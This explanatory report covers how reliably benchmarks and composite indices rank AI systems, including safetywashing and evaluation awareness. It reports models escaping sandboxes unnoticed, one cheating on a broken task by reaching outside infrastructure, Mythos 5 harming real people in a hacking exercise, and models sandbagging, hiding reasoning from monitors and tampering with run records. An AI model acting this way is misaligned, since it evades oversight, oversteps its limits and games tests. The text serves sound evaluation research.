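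The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and most models did not run in all of them. On USACO, 13 models and two scaffolds produced 14 pairs, so only one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of the 24 models did. The statistical model has to fill such gaps with assumptions. Online-Mind2Web has better coverage, with ten of its 13 models in both scaffolds, but the 95% interval for agreement still runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The estimates may also depend on which scaffolds were chosen, because most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and these may differ more than two ordinary products would. The data support the broad finding that systems are easier to rank than models, but not a precise count of the scaffolds each benchmark needs.

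A study can test every model in every scaffold, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) did with ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks. Even then, the estimate of how well a model suits a scaffold depends on which other models are included. GLM-5.3-Flash seemed to gain 4.6 points from suiting a scaffold called Goose, but only 1.9 points after the analysts removed Qwen3.8.

### When another benchmark is worth more

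A ranking of models for agent work in general should also hold on new benchmarks, which adds two sources of error. Some models suit particular benchmarks, and some pairings of model and scaffold work on one benchmark but not on another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed between benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks. Squaring the standard deviations they publish gives a variance of about 0.61 between models. With b benchmarks, s scaffolds and n tasks in total, the error is:

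0.27/b + 0.13/s + 0.30/(b × s) + 0.77/n + 3.29/(n × s)

The terms represent, in order, the match between model and benchmark, the match between model and scaffold, the matches specific to one benchmark, the match between model and task, and the residual. Reliability is again the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error. The table starts from 124 tasks, the average number in the nine benchmarks.

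| Benchmarks | Tasks in total | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 1 | 124 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1,240 | 1 | 1,240 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 124 | 2 | 248 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 124 | 1 | 124 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 124 | 2 | 248 | 0.82 |

Spreading the same 124 tasks over nine benchmarks improves the ranking's reliability far more than using ten times as many tasks or adding a second scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which allows for uncertainty in the variances, rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 with the same number of tasks. The Harbor-Index data show a similar pattern.

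After the switch to nine benchmarks, the match between model and scaffold is the largest remaining source of error, but the size of that error is very uncertain. Adding a second scaffold would raise reliability from 0.86 to 0.90 if the error is at the low end of its 95% interval, and from 0.56 to 0.71 if it is at the high end.

Breadth can also save money. Running the full set of nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. Hardy and colleagues tested smaller samples by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks from each benchmark. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. Like Ndzomga's study, this shows that a smaller test loses little information, but it doesn't show that the full ranking is right.

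A comparison with four outside benchmarks gives better evidence that the ranking is meaningful. The estimated model effects ordered about 89% of model pairs the same way as the outside benchmarks, compared with about 73% for a plain average of scores. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the advantage was not statistically clear on any of the four benchmarks.

The reliability of the pooled ranking depends on how well the benchmarks separate the models, as well as on how many benchmarks there are. Removing CORE-Bench reduced reliability more than removing any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench separates the models best. A new benchmark that does not separate the models would add much less than CORE-Bench does.

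### The reliability of a safety composite

All nine benchmarks measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they refuse harmful requests or resist attacks, so the variances may not apply to safety benchmarks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is closer to a safety evaluation because it tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. One model was the most compliant when the scaffold included a reviewer and the least compliant when the model had to search for the policy. But the test for an interaction across all the models was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

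Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of his four safety benchmarks, treating both benchmarks and set-ups as samples from larger groups. The analysis covered the five models that had results on every benchmark in all four set-ups. The reliability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. At 0.251, the composite would rank a random pair of models correctly about two thirds of the time. That rate would be 50% at the bottom of the interval and 89% at the top.

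So wide an interval mostly shows that five models are too few to tell whether the composite works. It does not show that the composite is worthless, since 0.879 would be very good. Gringras calculated the interval by drawing five models at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed. A typical draw contains only three or four different models, so the result depends heavily on which ones it includes. The benchmarks and set-ups stayed the same in every draw, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only four of each.

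The estimate also changes with the analysis. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing results, but falls to 0.00 with the faulty records that Gringras later excluded. The interval includes zero every time. Gringras concludes that a single composite should not decide whether to deploy a model. That is reasonable, because anyone relying on the composite for that decision should first show that it is reliable.

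Opus 4.6 ranked first in all four set-ups, but the coefficient of 0.251 also reflects whether the order would hold on other safety benchmarks. The match between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance in this analysis, so adding benchmarks would help most. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise the coefficient to 0.51. If 0.251 were exactly right, reaching 0.75 would take roughly 36 benchmarks, but the interval is too wide to plan a test around that number.

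Safety tests often need a judge, which adds another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between judges dominated the variation in ratings on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. It analysed ratings of individual responses, so it does not show that a different judge would change the models' ranking. But if some judges favour particular models, adding tasks will not remove that error, so the tester should average over several judges.

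A pass mark is harder to support than a ranking. Suppose a regulator accepts only agents that behave safely in 95% of cases. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by three points leaves their order unchanged but could make several of them fail. Task and scaffold effects that shift all models' scores equally cancel out in a ranking, but they count as errors when scores are compared with a pass mark. When Hardy and colleagues counted these effects as errors, reliability fell on all nine benchmarks and stayed near zero on several, even with more tasks.

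Even a coefficient near 1 would not show that a test measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues' "hibiscus" test could rank models very reliably if some consistently use the word more often than others.

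## When do capability and awareness of being tested pass for safety?

A safety test can reliably rank models by general capability, or by how readily they recognise that they are being tested, instead of by safety. Both traits belong to the model, so giving every model the same items, judge and scaffold does not remove their effect on the ranking.

### Benchmarks that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow capability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models furthest apart, and used this sum as each model's capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank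 correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about as strongly barely differs from a capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, higher scores always mean greater safety.

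| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 79%, 62% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 78%, 89% |
| Resistance to altered or tricky text (ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++) | 82%, 66%, 46% |
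| Social bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, ambiguous BBQ questions) | 33%, 29%, −37% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that bypass safeguards (three attack types) | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Resisting sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81% to −88% |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 81% means that TruthfulQA and a capability test would rank about four in five pairs of models in the same order. A developer could therefore move up the TruthfulQA ranking by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They judged about half of the benchmarks they studied to be at risk of this.

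With only 26 models, the figures are approximate. The 95% interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from roughly −10% to 60%, so its "low" correlation might not be low. The correlation for TruthfulQA is less uncertain, with an interval of about 60% to 90%.

Two halves of one benchmark can also correlate differently with capability. On BBQ, the correlation was 77% for questions whose passages supply the answer and −37% for ambiguous ones. The questions with answers in the passage largely test reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included them for comparison, but Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported results on them as a measure of safety.

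Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how capability gets into a score. The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, the expected score is:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

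Only the first term measures calibration. A weak model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. A strong model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it scores 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10, and ranks higher. Across chat models, the Brier measure correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure built from the first term alone correlated at 20.1%. If accuracy stays the same, the Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

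These correlations describe the models of 2024, and Ren and colleagues advise checking them again as training methods change. The sycophancy result may already be out of date. In Gringras's 2026 scaffold study, the stronger models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted sycophancy more often than Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 did. That study tested five models on a different set of questions, so it can't establish a new correlation, but it is a reason not to assume the old one still holds.

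Newer safety rankings can also diverge from capability rankings. The Center for AI Safety introduced its Risk Index in *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The index averages six tests, including resistance to jailbreaks, lying under pressure and harmful actions in text games. Gemini 3 Pro led the centre's capability rankings but came ninth on risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and came first on safety. Ren and several others who wrote *Safetywashing* worked at the centre, so its staff had good reason to look for tests that don't repeat a capability ranking. However, the newsletter does not report a correlation between risk and capability, and two models' positions are not enough to establish one.

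### Inability that looks like restraint

The negative correlations at the bottom of the table create the opposite problem. WMDP gives models lower scores for knowing dangerous facts, so the model that knows the fewest ranks first. That is a reasonable way to measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help. GPT-2, an example from Yu and colleagues, would do very well because it cannot design a weapon at all.

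For agents, testers can separate the two by recording attempts as well as successes. Suppose two agents each face 100 opportunities to copy confidential files:

| | Attempts | Successes | Successes per opportunity | Successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent H | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| Agent J | 90 | 9 | 9% | 10% |

A ranking by successes would rank H and J equally. But H usually leaves the files alone, while J usually tries to take them and fails. If J's developer made it as skilled as H without changing how often it tries, J would succeed 81 times. Someone deciding whether to give either agent more powerful tools needs to know how often it tries, which is in the attempts column.

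The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published figures of this kind in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The tests used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

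If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16%, of all runs. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded in 15% of its attempts would have escaped unnoticed almost as often. The news report does not give the earlier models' refusal rates, so we cannot tell which model escaped unnoticed least often overall. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi similarly writes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could be both Anthropic's best-aligned model to date and the one whose failures would be most dangerous.

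Counting only successful harm would also have missed a case that AISI describes from its cyber tests, because the model did no damage. Staff had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test infrastructure. AISI also warns that its monitor for cheating may miss some attempts, so its count is a lower bound.

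An agent that makes no attempt to misbehave may have declined, or it may not have noticed the opportunity. A tester can check by letting it carry out the same steps on harmless files. If it fails, its clean record is little evidence of whether it would be willing to misbehave. If it succeeds, restraint becomes a more plausible explanation. AISI, describing its tests of three Claude models, says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it can is much harder than finding out what it can do.

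Failure on the permitted task could also be deliberate. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, reports that models could sometimes hide their abilities when researchers prompted them to. AISI had not yet seen them do so spontaneously, so inability was the more likely explanation for most failures.

### Equal scores, unequal awareness

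When Anthropic tested its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). These rates are not comparable with AISI's 45%, because that figure is a share of attempts by models that researchers had asked to escape.

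Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, since it would take around 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

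The effect of awareness on a score depends on how the model behaves with and without it. If a model recognises a test in a share a of runs, then:

measured rate = a × rate when aware + (1 − a) × rate when unaware

Suppose two models each misbehave in 3% of runs. In the extreme case, they misbehave only when they do not recognise the test.

| | Recognises the test | Measured misbehaviour | Highest possible rate when unaware |
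|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 20% | 3% | 3 ÷ 0.80 = 3.75% |
| Model L | 96% | 3% | 3 ÷ 0.04 = 75% |

Model L might be as safe as K, but its score is much weaker evidence of that. Nearly all of L's runs show how it behaves when it suspects a test, and it presumably doesn't suspect one in most real use.

The 75% figure should not be read as an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is, or acting differently. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that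 level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If model L's awareness were 43% instead of 96%, its highest possible rate when unaware would fall from 75% to about 5%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different scenarios and definitions, so they do not form a trend.

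The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is harder to attribute to awareness alone. If the two models would behave identically when unaware, and awareness stops all misbehaviour, Mythos 5.2 would need to recognise the test in at least 92% of scenarios to bring 39% down to 3.1%. Recognising it in 43% of scenarios would bring misbehaviour down only to about 22%. If awareness in Anthropic's sandbox was closer to the 43% than to the 96%, most of the improvement came from something else, probably training. However, nobody has published the awareness rate for those scenarios, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness made newer models behave better.

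Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people, so mistaking the situation for a game may not fully explain the attacks. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence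 even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous whatever its motives.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when a model suspects it is being tested. To measure how much weaker, a tester could compare runs that contain signs of a test, such as implausible tool responses, with matched runs that have those signs removed. The difference in misbehaviour would give an estimate of the cues' effect. OpenAI did something similar for monitoring, and 凤凰网科技 reports that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when researchers told them a monitor was watching. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, a buyer cannot know how far to discount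 the 3.1%.

### When written reasoning changes its meaning

Testers often judge a model's awareness and intent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This works only if the model writes down what influences its actions, and training can change how much it writes down.

Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as changing a test instead of fixing the code. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, so either could explain a drop in mentions.

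If two models each take 100 shortcuts, but one mentions 90 of them in its reasoning and the other, after such training, mentions only 60, a tester who reads only the reasoning would rank the second as safer. A judge that misses more of one model's failures than another's distorts the ranking in the same way. A tester could correct for this by dividing the number of visible shortcuts by the share that each model mentions, but would first need another way to detect the shortcuts that go unmentioned.

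Some models can also leave particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to. In AISI's tests, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often models do this without instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as only weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

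Models also need to write out less of their working. AISI found that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In the technical report behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, as 凤凰网科技 reports.

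Models' written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning in those cases remained transparent. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. A ranking based on incriminating statements is therefore most credible for long, difficult tasks and for models with similar training histories.

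Counting remarks such as "this may be a test" can also mislead as a measure of test awareness, because a model that has learned to leave them out will look less aware than one that writes them. Anthropic's 43% figure is less vulnerable to this error because it relies on internal states as well as text, but its accuracy depends on how well the investigator's tools read those states.

### Is it right to adjust for capability?

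Capability can inflate a safety score, so an analyst might want to subtract its effect. The usual method is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and rank the models by how far they exceed the prediction. Suppose model M scores 90 against a predicted 92, and model N scores 70 against a predicted 60. N would rank first because it exceeds its prediction by ten points, while M falls two points short.

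For a buyer, that could be the wrong order. If the test measures how often an agent avoids paying the wrong supplier, M makes fewer dangerous mistakes. That may be because it reads invoices better, but the money is just as safe. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but point out that they can do more harm if misused. The causal rule for choosing adjustments also excludes anything the system itself affects. Capability is part of the system being ranked, so the rule doesn't generally justify adjusting for it.

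Adjustment makes more sense for someone who funds safety research and wants to know whether M's developer did anything beyond building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues mostly have this question in mind. They argue that if a safety property improves with capability anyway, researchers should work on problems that will remain in stronger models. Their argument is about where extra effort would help most, so it holds even if the improvement is real.

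Even for the funder, a correlation across models does not show how much capability contributed to the safety scores, because developers often give their stronger models better safety training too. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, help a little. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability, compared with 81% among chat models. Most of the association on that benchmark therefore seems to exist before developers do most of their safety training.

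## What do the weights in a composite index do to the order?

Building a composite index involves choosing the indicators, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and combining them into one score. Each step can change the order, even if every underlying measurement is correct. Statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission wrote the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It deals with rankings of countries, but the arithmetic is the same for AI systems.

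### Three systems, three possible winners

Suppose an index of three AI systems has two indicators:

| System | Harmful requests refused | Hours needed to break the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| P | 98% | 10 |
| Q | 94% | 40 |
| R | 90% | 60 |

An index based only on refusals ranks P first, and one based only on hours ranks R first. When the index includes both, the winner depends on the scaling. Min-max scaling gives the worst entry 0, the best 1 and the others a score in between. With this scaling and equal weights, Q ranks first with 0.55, while P and R each score 0.50.

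Another common method divides each score by the best one. R then ranks first with 0.96, ahead of Q with 0.81 and P with 0.58. The hours differ sixfold, while all three refusal scores are within a tenth of the best, so the hours affect the order much more. If the builder goes back to min-max scaling but gives refusals 70% of the weight, P ranks first with 0.70.

Min-max scaling also makes each score depend on which other systems are in the ranking. Suppose we add system S, with 92% refusals and 310 hours. The hours for P, Q and R now fall in the bottom sixth of the scale. Q's overall score drops from 0.55 to 0.30 while P's stays at 0.50, so P now ranks above Q, although neither system has changed.

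Replacing scores with ranks limits the effect of extreme values, but the order can still depend on which entrants are included. In one of the OECD's examples, seven indicators each rank four countries, and a country earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. The totals put the countries in the order a, b, c, d. If we remove d, which came last, and award the points again, the order becomes c, b, a.

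The treatment of missing data can also change the order. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI, and fills most gaps with the average for similar countries. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda, which had many gaps, moved by ten places or more under a different treatment.

How a builder groups indicators can also set weights by accident. If eight of ten indicators concern written policies and two concern test results, weighting the indicators equally gives policies 80% of the total. Averaging within each group first, then averaging the two groups, would give policies 50%.

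### Declared weight and real influence

An indicator's nominal weight is the weight the index declares for it. In a weighted average, nominal weights work as exchange rates between indicators. If refusals have a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.3, a system can make up for losing two points on privacy by gaining one on refusals. Most readers instead take the weights to mean how much each indicator affects the result.

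Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure that influence with a quantity they call the main effect:

main effect of x = Var(E[y | x]) ÷ Var(y)

Here y is the overall score, x is the score on one indicator, and E[y | x] is the average overall score among entries with a given value of x. The indicator's main effect is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the overall scores. It is the share of the variance in overall scores that would disappear, on average, if we could hold that indicator fixed.

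Take two independent indicators with equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 30 points. The variance of the overall score is:

0.5² × 10² + 0.5² × 30² = 25 + 225 = 250

The first indicator accounts for 10% of the variance (25 ÷ 250) and the second for 90%. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give them equal influence, as would rescaling both to the same standard deviation.

When indicators are correlated, they can have unequal influence on an index even if their weights and spread are equal. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a university dean grades staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal standard deviations. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are unrelated to either. The main effects are 66% for teaching, 66% for administration and 23% for publications. They add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration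 carry some of the same information. Similarly, an AI index that averages several safety benchmarks, all of which follow capability, would give capability more influence than any single weight suggests.

Real indices show large mismatches. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries, had four indicators in 2009:

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Main effect |
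|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| Income per person | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The four indicators correlate so strongly (0.70 to 0.81) that each ranks countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic".

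They also examined two university rankings from 2008. In the Shanghai ranking, the six indicators had weights of 10% or 20%. When the main effects were rescaled to add up to 100%, each indicator's share was between 14% and 19%. In the Times Higher Education ranking, the shares were further from the declared weights. The ratio of teachers to students, its main measure of teaching, had a weight of 20% but a share of only 9%. The opinions of academics and employers had a combined weight of 50% and a share of about 61%.

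Changing the weights often cannot make each indicator's influence match its declared importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that five indices would need to achieve this match. Four of the five would need at least one negative weight, so an entry would lose marks for doing better on that indicator.

The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which gave equal weight to a country's use of resources and to a pillar called Sustainable World. Resource use accounted for about two thirds of the variance and Sustainable World for less than a tenth, because some of the index's pillars were negatively correlated. Weights of 16% for resource use and 41% for Sustainable World would have given them equal influence. Paruolo and colleagues discussed the problem with the developers and judged the 2010 edition considerably better.

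An indicator's main effect describes how much it separates the current entrants, but an indicator can also be important for other reasons. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven leading models run a simulated online clothing shop. Continuity, the share of working periods that the model attended, has 10% of the weight, but all seven models scored 1.000 on it, so it did not affect their order. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.52 on continuity in a separate test with a different scaffold. A safety index might likewise keep an indicator that every entrant passes, so that any entrant that gets worse on it would still be penalized.

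Nominal weights are the right guide to what an entrant should improve, because they determine how much a rise in one score adds to the total. Paruolo and colleagues suggest using main effects for this, but main effects don't measure that gain. In the 2009 index, a country that raised its enrolment score by ten points and changed nothing else would gain 1.1 points overall, while the same rise in its life expectancy score would add 3.3.

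### When strength in one area offsets failure in another

A weighted average allows compensation, meaning that a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. Suppose one system scores 90 on refusing harmful requests and 10 on protecting personal data, while another scores 45 on both. Which ranks first depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | (90, 10) | (45, 45) |
|---|---|---|
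| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 45 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 30 | 45 |
| Distance to optimum | 36 | 45 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 45 |

The distance-to-optimum rule comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, who ranked 26 models, now old, on safety and capability together. With both scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) ÷ 2)

The index measures how far a model is from full marks on both safety and capability. It squares the shortfalls, so one large shortfall counts more than two moderate ones. Li and colleagues chose this rule to encourage developers to improve safety and capability together.

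The rule limits how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other, but it doesn't prevent it. A model with full marks for capability and none for safety would still score 29 out of 100, whereas its geometric mean would be zero. A model with 60 for safety and 90 for capability scores 71, ahead of one with 80 for safety and 60 for capability, which scores 68, so the overall ranking is not a ranking by safety. The safety score is also a plain average over dozens of tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.90, but scored 0.25 on a test of whether it resists prompt extraction.

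The right rule for combining safety scores depends on how the harm happens. Adding them is often right for accidents. If an agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier and sometimes deletes the wrong file, the total expected damage is the sum of the expected damage from each, so fewer wrong payments can offset more deleted files. The weights should then reflect how often each situation arises and how much damage each failure does.

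An average of safety scores is a poor guide to how well a system resists deliberate attacks, because attackers look for the weakest point. A system that blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons but only 10% of requests for help with hacking will still assist with most hacking requests, so its lowest score is more informative than its average. Where the law sets a minimum for each kind of safety, an index can require every system to meet all the minimums before its scores are averaged.

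The geometric mean is a compromise, and its results depend on where the scale puts zero. Many countries in the responsible AI index score zero on some indicators, which can reduce a geometric mean to zero. When Adeleke and colleagues tested a geometric version, they first added 50 to each of the three main scores, then subtracted 50 from the result. With this adjustment, the profile (90, 10) gets 42 instead of 30.

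The published ranking uses an arithmetic mean with a penalty. The index multiplies a country's score by 0.96 if its government uses one AI system that the index classes as an unacceptable risk, and by 0.90 if it uses four or more. The penalty is meant to prevent good performance elsewhere from fully offsetting misuse. But a country that scores 80 before the penalty and uses four such systems ends up with 72, still ahead of a country that scores 70 and uses none.

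A dispute over the Human Development Index shows that limiting compensation has its own drawback. In 2010 the UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric one so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully offset a low score on another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in a World Bank working paper that the new formula had sharply reduced the value placed on longer life in poor countries.

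In an equally weighted geometric mean, the number of income points needed to offset the loss of one life-expectancy point is the income score divided by the life-expectancy score. A country that scores 20 for income and 50 for life expectancy needs only 0.4 income points. A country that scores 80 on both needs a full point, as every country would under an equally weighted arithmetic mean. A poor country could therefore rise in the index through modest economic growth while its life expectancy fell.

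Ravallion agreed that the dimensions should not be perfect substitutes, but wanted a different formula and a clearer statement of the trade-offs. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three dimensions would have had similar influence on the 2010 ranking under either mean, so main effects could not have revealed the problem Ravallion identified.

### Who should set the weights?

No statistical test can establish how much privacy should count relative to resistance to attack. The OECD treats all weights as value judgements, however the index's builder arrives at them.

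Most composite indices use equal weights, as the UNDP does for its three dimensions. Supporters of equal weights value their simplicity and see no agreed alternative. A statistical check of the responsible AI index showed that its fairness indicator was somewhat redundant and could have had less weight, and environmental impact more. Adeleke and colleagues kept the weights equal because that was simpler and easier to explain. The OECD objects that equal weights can disguise the lack of any basis for them. They can also count the same thing twice when two indicators overlap.

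Other index builders ask experts about the weights. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators and the builder averages the results. The staff behind the responsible AI index used this method for its first edition, and the present weights build on the result: 60% for government policy, 30% for background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% for the work of civil society. The OECD consulted a group of experts on the weights for its fiscal advocacy index.

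Having experts set the weights can make an index more legitimate, but people struggle to divide points among more than about ten indicators, and experts may give more weight to problems they consider neglected than to those that matter most. For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, the OECD's handbook argues that ordinary voters are the right experts to ask.

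A third approach derives the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, gives more weight to indicators that vary together. This avoids arguments about values, but the weights then don't reflect how much each indicator matters. That is risky for safety because an indicator of a rare, catastrophic failure may be unrelated to the others and receive almost no weight.

The "benefit of the doubt" method, which the economist Laurens Cherchye and others have applied to social policy, gives each country the weights that make it look best. No government can then complain that the weights were unfair to it. However, each country is scored with different weights, and several can tie for first place.

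The choice of weights can change the order a great deal. The OECD recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure, for 23 countries with five sets of weights. Finland came first or joint first every time, but Norway ranked anywhere from fifth to 16th on the same data.

Some statisticians oppose combining the indicators at all. The economist Andrew Sharpe called them non-aggregators in 2004 and reported that their main objection is that the weighting is arbitrary. Aggregators reply that a single number can capture something real and attracts attention from the media and policymakers. They could add that someone who reads ten separate indicators still weighs them mentally, with weights nobody else can inspect.

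An index can also rank entries without letting large leads on some indicators offset losses on others. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, proposed comparing candidates two at a time. Applied to an index, his method compares each pair of entries on every indicator and gives the indicator's weight to the entry that scores better. The size of the lead doesn't count, so a weight does express importance.

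Condorcet also found the method's main weakness, which is that it can fail to produce a consistent order. In an example with 60 equally weighted indicators, a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25.

### Testing whether the order depends on the weights

A weight-sensitivity test shows which positions in a ranking depend on disputed weights. StoreBench measures capability rather than safety, but it is small enough to work through by hand. Its overall score gives 70% of the weight to business (growth in the shop's assets), 20% to reliability (sending orders on time and handling returns) and 10% to continuity.

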